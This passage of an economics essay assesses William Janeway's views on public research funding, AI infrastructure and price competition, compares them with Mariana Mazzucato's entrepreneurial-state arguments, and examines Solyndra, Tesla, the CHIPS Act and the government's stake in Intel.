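It is less clear how many researchers have emigrated because of the disruption. Janeway cites a poll by the journal Nature in which three quarters of respondents were considering leaving the United States. ITIF and AAU both report this as three quarters of scientists, which is a mistake because people who are thinking of leaving are more likely to answer such a poll. In a later and more useful Nature survey of 1,000 NIH-funded researchers, 13 percent said their laboratory had lost people to other countries because of the disruption to funding.

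Janeway was right about what the administration wanted to do but too pessimistic about whether anyone would stop it. He wrote that the concept of a public good was "gone" for the time being, yet Congress kept funding public research.

Janeway ought to answer the administration's argument, made by the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that more money has not brought more discovery. ITIF, which opposes the cuts, agrees that research productivity has fallen since the 1980s. It wants to move money toward engineering and industries that matter in the competition with China, a version of Janeway's idea of a mission. But low productivity is a weak reason for cutting total funding. ITIF cites work by Fieldhouse and Mertens, who credit non-defense public research with about a quarter of business productivity growth since the Second World War. Janeway complained that the administration's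 program would leave only the Defense Department more or less intact, so it would spare military research and cut the kind that Fieldhouse and Mertens credit with raising productivity.

### Who pays for AI infrastructure

Janeway compares AI's data centers and power supply to the railroad tracks, electricity grids and fiber-optic cable of earlier booms. In 2025 most of the money for AI came from the large technology companies, with some from investors such as SoftBank. He noted that borrowing was starting to grow. In his model the state is a patient early funder, but it does not play that role here. He expects the state to matter later, as it did when railroads and power companies kept going bankrupt and governments stepped in "to protect competitors from themselves".

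The government is already helping the AI industry rather than waiting for the bankruptcies. Data & Society (2026), a research institute in New York, reports that the Trump administration is taking on some of the risks of building data centers and energy infrastructure, and is opening new markets for the industry. The administration has also ordered agencies to loosen environmental and permitting rules. Its stated aim is global technological dominance, which is a mission in Janeway's sense. But the Air Force in the early 1960s paid for chips that hardly anyone else would buy, whereas this policy makes it cheaper for rich companies to build what they already wanted. That makes it harder to argue that the technology would have come later without the government's help.

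### How rivals can price themselves into losses

Janeway expects the state to step in because competition pushes the price of AI services toward marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer. That cost is low, so suppliers charging that price can't recover their high fixed costs, which they pay however many customers they have.

Suppose that two companies each spend $10 billion a year on data centers and models, and that each customer costs another $20 a year to serve. There are 200 million customers, split evenly between them. At a price of $130, each company takes in $13 billion, spends $12 billion and earns $1 billion. If one of them cuts its price to $110 and wins 60 million of its rival's customers, its profit rises to $4.4 billion, while the rival loses $5.6 billion. The rival therefore matches the cut, the customers go back, and both are worse off than before:

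| Price per customer | Annual profit or loss of each company |
|---|---|
| $130 | $1 billion profit |
| $110 | $1 billion loss |
| $70 | $5 billion loss |
| $20 | $10 billion loss |

Either company can still gain for a while by undercutting the other again. Neither wants to close, because the data centers already exist and any price above $20 helps pay for them.

The losses end when the companies stop competing or one of them disappears. A single supplier with all 200 million customers would have an average cost of $70, against $120 for each of the two rivals. It could charge far more than $70, so a government might allow the monopoly but limit its price. Janeway says railroads and electricity went through bankruptcies of this kind, and that such industries have often matured into a regulated monopoly or an oligopoly of a few large suppliers. He adds in *In Search Of The AI Bubble's Economic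 Fundamentals* (November 2025) that some formed cartels.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) proposes treating AI as a utility, with local or regional ownership, as with water and electricity, and strict rules on how operators balance customers' fees against raising money for new infrastructure.

A price war is a more convincing forecast for AI than a regulated monopoly. Electricity became a local monopoly largely because running a second set of wires down every street is wasteful. AI services use the existing internet, so customers can switch suppliers without new wires. DeLong expects freely available models to help keep prices low, so that most of the benefit goes to users. A government could grant one company a monopoly, but it would struggle to stop people from using a model they had downloaded. AI companies also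 face fixed costs repeatedly because they have to train new models to keep up, whereas a railroad could use the same tunnel for a century.

Janeway's doubts about demand have held up less well. In November 2025 he cited a survey in which 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, and estimates that only about 11 million people paid for ChatGPT. The journalist Derek Thompson wrote in 2026 that AI revenue was surging along with spending, and that the payments firm Stripe had never seen a generation of companies grow revenue so fast. Thompson had become less confident that AI was a bubble. But growing revenue does not settle the argument about prices, since both companies in the example could double their customers and still lose money if they kept undercutting each other.

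### Whether AI will make scientists redundant

In April 2025, Janeway dismissed the possibility that machines could do science by themselves, which would make the fight over university budgets matter much less. He attributed the idea to the "extreme fringe" of Silicon Valley, people who imagine that artificial general intelligence will merge discovery, invention and deployment into a single instant and make the innovation system obsolete. He gave no reasons for dismissing it, but he had probably given some two months earlier in "In AI We Trust?", an essay that, according to Project Syndicate's *William H. Janeway*, explains why even cutting-edge innovations are not immune to an unpredictable world.

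The idea about discovery no longer looks fringe. In July 2025, three months after the essay appeared, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. AI systems have since progressed from competition problems to research mathematics.

Much of Janeway's system still holds despite these successes. Mathematics is unusually easy to automate because a computer can check a proof without a laboratory. Researchers have to test a proposed drug in cells, then animals, then patients, and a new kind of battery has to survive years of use and find buyers.

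If AI speeds up the early stages of research, later stages such as testing may become the bottleneck. Scientists would then have more hypotheses than their laboratories could test, though better laboratory robots might reduce the backlog.

In that case, AI would make shared laboratory equipment more valuable, because there would be more ideas to test with it. The 15 percent cap would have cut the payments that help universities buy and run that equipment.

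## How governments should back companies: Janeway and Mazzucato

A government that wants companies to develop a technology can give them grants, lend them money, buy their products or buy their shares. Janeway would rather it bought their products. Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, tells much the same history of innovation as he does, but she also wants the public to share in the profits.

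### The entrepreneurial state

Mazzucato made her case in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), her name for a state that takes risks and creates markets as well as repairing market failures. Her best-known example is the iPhone. Governments in America and Europe paid for early research behind its touchscreen, satellite positioning and voice assistant, and Apple turned the results into something people wanted to buy. In *Innovation*, a joint review of her book and Janeway's, Madrick (2014) reports that she also credits the NIH with about 75 percent of the major drug breakthroughs between 1993 and 2004.

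In a working paper, Mazzucato (2015) argues that governments facing problems such as climate change need a case for creating markets alongside the theory of market failure, which she does not reject. Somebody has to choose which solutions to pursue, and repairing market failures one at a time does not settle which ones. She prefers to choose through a mission with a defined public goal. In an interview with Gilman in *The Mission-Oriented Government*, she contrasts this with an industrial strategy that is just a list of sectors to subsidize.

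Mazzucato's most distinctive argument is that taxpayers should get some of the gains if they bear the early risk. Her proposals include royalties on publicly funded inventions, repayment of grants by companies that succeed, state investment banks and public shareholdings. In *Making Industrial Strategy Great Again* (2026), an essay for Foreign Affairs, she also calls for enforceable conditions requiring companies that receive public money to reinvest their profits, improve wages and training, and keep their prices affordable.

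### Who should profit

Janeway and Mazzucato have apparently never debated each other at length in print, so this comparison draws on their separate writings. Both think that the great public investments come from missions and that market failure justifies too few of them. They disagree about what should happen once the research works. Mazzucato thinks venture capitalists pull out too quickly and push companies toward whatever will please the stock market. Janeway thinks speculators can find uses for a new technology in a way the state can't. In a passage Madrick quotes, he writes that this work "remains the realm of entrepreneurial finance, the world of bubbles and crashes".

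Janeway's career gives some support to both him and Mazzucato. He and his partners put about $6 million into Covad, an internet company that went public in 1999, and made about $1 billion. Covad soon went bankrupt. Janeway sees failures like this as a necessary part of experimenting at scale. But the internet came out of public research, so Mazzucato could fairly ask why the investors who got out in time should keep so much of the money.

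Companies that benefit from public funding return some of it through tax, as Stian Westlake points out in *Some thoughts on The Entrepreneurial State*, a sympathetic critique from Nesta, a British innovation foundation. When he wrote, British corporation tax raised more than £40 billion a year, against a science budget of about £5 billion. Consumers gain too. Westlake cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovative companies capture only about 2 percent of the value they create.

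Westlake also doubts that a government could run the royalty scheme. An engine maker like Rolls-Royce uses hundreds of pieces of research, and officials would have to decide how much of its profit each one had produced. Even Israel's innovation agency, which does collect royalties, stops once a company has repaid its grant with interest. Madrick replies that Apple and others avoid so much tax that the public doesn't get its return through taxes. Westlake answers that a company able to dodge taxes could also dodge a royalty, and that governments have far more experience of chasing taxes. This argument is convincing against royalties but weaker against shareholdings, since a government at least knows what shares it owns. Westlake warns, though, that majority owners can dilute a minority stake.

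### By-products of military spending

The main objection to Mazzucato is that the government did not intend the commercial successes she credits to it. Mingardi (2015), in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, argues that a program counts as industrial policy only if the government is deliberately trying to promote industry. The Pentagon did not fund computer networks to create online shopping. Mazzucato traces the iPhone's touchscreen partly to Wayne Westerman, a publicly funded doctoral student who co-founded a touchscreen company. Mingardi points out that the NSF supported about 2,000 such students a year and could hardly have chosen Westerman because it foresaw his effect on telephones. If the commercial benefits were luck, they do not show that a government can deliberately create a new industry.

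American Affairs, a policy journal, has published a partial reply. It describes the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chipmaking, as a continuation of the economic statecraft that defense agencies practiced throughout the Cold War. On this view, the government deliberately pursued technological leadership, but that does not mean it planned the smartphone.

Mingardi's point does little to weaken Janeway's history, because Janeway already assumes a state willing to pay without knowing what will follow. It is a stronger objection to Janeway's advice. The Air Force bought silicon transistors for its aircraft, so it knew what they had to do and could tell whether they did it. An agency that orders batteries to create a battery industry has to guess what other customers will want.

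Even a buyer with a real need may not create a wider market. The military, for example, has no particular reason to make sure that civilians will want what it orders. Westlake's essay for Nesta points out that the American submarine fleet was a patient and expert customer for pressurized water reactors, but its orders did not lead to cheap nuclear power everywhere. In *What Drives Innovation* (2023), Janeway writes that Intel refused to enter a Pentagon competition for a new microprocessor because the Pentagon wanted absolute performance, while commercial buyers cared about performance for the price.

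### Solyndra and Tesla

Solyndra was an American solar company that borrowed more than $500 million from the federal government under Barack Obama's stimulus program. Its alternative to silicon panels looked attractive while silicon was expensive. Then the price of silicon collapsed, competitors undercut Solyndra, and it went bankrupt in 2011. Mazzucato partly blames private investors for losing patience, although they had put in $1.1 billion.

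Janeway blames the form of the support. In 2013 he told the Breakthrough Institute that loan guarantees for startups were "a really bad idea", because "start-ups shouldn't have debt to anyone." He wanted the government to act "as a customer, not as a bank" and order better batteries and solar cells. If the government had asked for the cheapest solar power, a maker of silicon panels, not Solyndra, would probably have won the contract. That would have been the right result, and taxpayers would have paid only for the panels they received.

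Nine years later, in his 2022 Project Syndicate review, Janeway praised a government loan to another startup, Tesla, without mentioning his earlier objection. He recalled that Tesla received $465 million in 2009, when it was still struggling to learn how to make electric cars. The loan was more than twice the venture capital Tesla had raised, and Janeway called it "critical" to raising nearly $20 billion from financial markets afterwards.

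The statements are compatible if the first is advice about what governments should do and the second describes what happened, since a risky form of support can still work once. But then Tesla is poor evidence for his rule that governments should be customers, because the government helped it as a lender. Together, the statements suggest that Janeway cares more about whether the state gets involved early than about how it provides the money.

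His objection to debt also doesn't apply to Mazzucato's alternative, which is for the state to own shares. Suppose a government puts $100 million into each of ten startups. Seven fail, two survive without growing, and one becomes twenty times as valuable. If the money went out as loans with total interest of 20 percent, the three survivors would repay $360 million and the government would lose $640 million. If it had bought shares, they would be worth $2.2 billion. Mazzucato wants the state to own part of the winners so that gains from companies like Tesla can cover losses from companies like Solyndra. A lender gets the same interest from Tesla however large it becomes.

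The actual loan program doesn't seem to have been nearly so risky. Madrick reports that only about 2 percent of the projects with federal financing had gone bankrupt by 2014. If all the loans had been the same size and the failed projects had repaid nothing, an extra 2 percent or so from the other borrowers would have covered the loss. Solyndra's loan was large, so the actual loss may have been higher. Still, such a low failure rate suggests most of the borrowers were much safer than startups, and loans are a sensible way to fund safe borrowers.

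### Janeway's procurement method and chips

Janeway approved of Joe Biden's industrial policy. In his January 2023 essay, he wrote that China had copied the American partnership between government and business so successfully that Biden had "rediscovered and revived it at home" through laws such as the CHIPS and Science Act. He also praised the Inflation Reduction Act for treating climate change as a reason to intervene in markets, but noted that it relied mostly on tax incentives and had only made more direct action possible.

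Two months later, in his interview with Project Syndicate, he described how he would like governments to buy new technology. He took the method from the economist Michael Kremer, and it has four steps:

1. The government specifies what a product must do, without saying how.
2. Any company may compete to supply it.
3. The winner gets a contract for a pilot version.
4. If the pilot works, the government commits in advance to buy a larger quantity.

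Janeway says this avoids picking winners, because the government chooses a goal and competition determines which company wins. He sees it as a formal version of what the Pentagon did for computers and chips. His recent example is Operation Warp Speed, the American program that ordered Covid vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. But *Back Down to Earth*, a reply to Mazzucato in Boston Review, points out that the vaccines built on NIH-funded basic research and years of earlier work on getting mRNA into human cells.

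Chips are a harder case. Suppose a Taiwanese factory can supply a chip for $100 and a new American factory can make it for $150. If the government commits to buying 10 million of the American chips, it pays $500 million more than it would for imports, but nothing if the factory never delivers. The commitment also guarantees the supplier $1.5 billion in sales if it delivers, which a grant toward the building would not do.

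But an advanced chip factory costs many billions of dollars, so a commitment on this scale would hardly affect the decision to build one. The government is also no longer the main buyer of integrated circuits, as it was in the early 1960s, so it would have to subsidize private purchases too. And only three companies, TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and Intel, could plausibly enter the competition at the most advanced level.

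A more basic difficulty is that the price gap might never close. The learning curve brought down the cost of early integrated circuits, but some of the extra cost of an American factory comes from its location. In *The Do's and Don'ts of industrial policy*, an article for the George W. Bush Presidential Center, Clark puts average pay in the industry at about $84,000 in the United States and $46,000 in Taiwan. The difference is partly because many of the American jobs are in research. If experience does not remove the price gap, the government has to keep covering it.

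That might be worth doing for security. Janeway told Project Syndicate that China had forced Americans to recognize that "strategic leadership depends on more than primacy in design". American companies take almost half of the chip industry's revenue, but only about 10 percent of manufacturing happens in the United States, and Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Janeway also recommends that governments copy the Pentagon's second-source rule. For chips, governments would pay for a design that a factory outside Taiwan could also make. This would be expensive, because engineers adapt an advanced design to one manufacturer's process, but it would directly address the dependence on Taiwan.

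Neither the January essay nor the March interview mentions export controls, although the United States had imposed broad restrictions on chip sales to China in October 2022. In March 2023 Janeway thought China was demonstrating how hard it is to go from follower to innovative leader. But by April 2025, again writing for Project Syndicate, he described China as making that change, and he thought Donald Trump was helping it do so by attacking American research.

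### What the CHIPS Act has achieved

The CHIPS Act mostly makes factories cheaper to build, and companies have built many of them. *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?* (Scissors 2025), a report for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, finds that private spending on building computer and electronics plants rose tenfold between 2021 and 2024, to $127 billion. Scissors adds that TSMC's new Arizona factory produces about as high a proportion of working chips as its factories in Taiwan, and calls the act "unambiguously successful" at raising private investment. This before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the construction would have happened without the act.

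Clark, who is more skeptical, tries to subtract the earlier trend. He estimates that companies announced about $300 billion of additional investment but are on track to spend only about $120 billion of it between 2023 and 2026, and perhaps another $60 billion over the following six years. He expects the American share of chip manufacturing to rise from 10 to about 14 percent, and its share of the most advanced chips to rise from zero to just over 25 percent. American Compass's *Chipping Away*, which supports the act, projects a similar 28 percent of the most advanced chips by 2032.

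Clark estimates that the factories will employ about 30,000 manufacturing workers for at least $32 billion in subsidies, or more than $1 million per job. This is a good argument against selling the act as a jobs program, but Congress passed it mainly for national security. Its supporters have more reason to worry about his estimate that the share of American chip purchases coming from China and Taiwan will fall by only 2 to 3 percentage points. The country would still have some advanced factories to rely on in a crisis, a benefit that Clark admits is hard to value.

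His evidence also supports Janeway's emphasis on customers. Every company with a grant has said it will invest the full amount only if its business grows enough, and Intel cut back its plans because demand was weak. The subsidies lower the cost of a factory but leave the company with the market risk. Scissors, who has little in common with Janeway politically, also puts demand first. His list of measures for strategic industries begins with durable government purchases and ends with subsidies for production, "if still needed".

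### The government as Intel's largest shareholder

Trump called the CHIPS Act a "horrible, horrible thing" and stopped paying its grants in early 2025. That August, his administration converted Intel's grants into shares. According to daily.dev's *The US government's Intel stake is now worth $36 billion*, the government used $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from a defense program to buy 9.9 percent of Intel at $20.47 a share.

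The government got no seat on the board. *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, published by the law and political economy site LPE Project, reports that the government must vote for management's board nominees and proposals, with a few exceptions. The administration also dropped the performance milestones that Intel had to meet to receive its grants. Intel made no new investment commitments in return, as Clark notes, so the deal gave taxpayers a share of the company without securing any more chipmaking.

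Wondrasek (2026), in *US Government Equity Stakes in Intel*, reported in July that the government's stake in Intel had gained about 494 percent on paper, or nearly $49 billion. These figures do not quite agree, since 494 percent of $8.9 billion is $44 billion, but either would make the stake worth more than $50 billion. Either gain would also exceed the $33 billion that the Biden administration committed to all its chip factory projects. A gain this large is what one would expect from Mazzucato's argument about winners paying for losers.

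Mazzucato still dislikes the Intel deal. In her 2026 essay she complains that the administration is using its stakes "to extract value retroactively" instead of steering companies toward a public goal. She had also criticized Biden for expanding production without making sure that working people gained from it. Her complaint about Intel is fair, because the government gave up the milestones that could have held the company to its plans. She wants governments both to share in the profits and to set conditions, but the deal shows that they can do the first without the second, and may find the first easier. The gain also doesn't prove that officials are good at choosing investments, since they took the shares as a way around grants the president disliked, and the price then went up.

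Public ownership could also spoil the open competitions that Janeway wants. A government that owns a tenth of Intel has a financial reason to prefer Intel's bid to Samsung's. In *The USG's Intel Stakes* (2025), Jared Bernstein quotes Larry Summers, the former treasury secretary, who thought the stake might be reasonable by itself but saw it as part of a pattern of arbitrary economic management.

Other companies may follow. FPRI's *America Incorporated* (2025), from a foreign policy think tank, reports that a growing number of senior officials share the venture capitalist's view that a subsidy without a share of the gains is inefficient. CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a 2026 discussion, describes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's proposal to give the government 5 percent of the company. OpenAI had plenty of access to private capital, so it would not be giving up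 the shares in exchange for a rescue. Mazzucato's argument that companies owe the public something for earlier research fits this case better than it fits Intel. But the government would be deciding how strictly to regulate a company while wanting its share price to rise.
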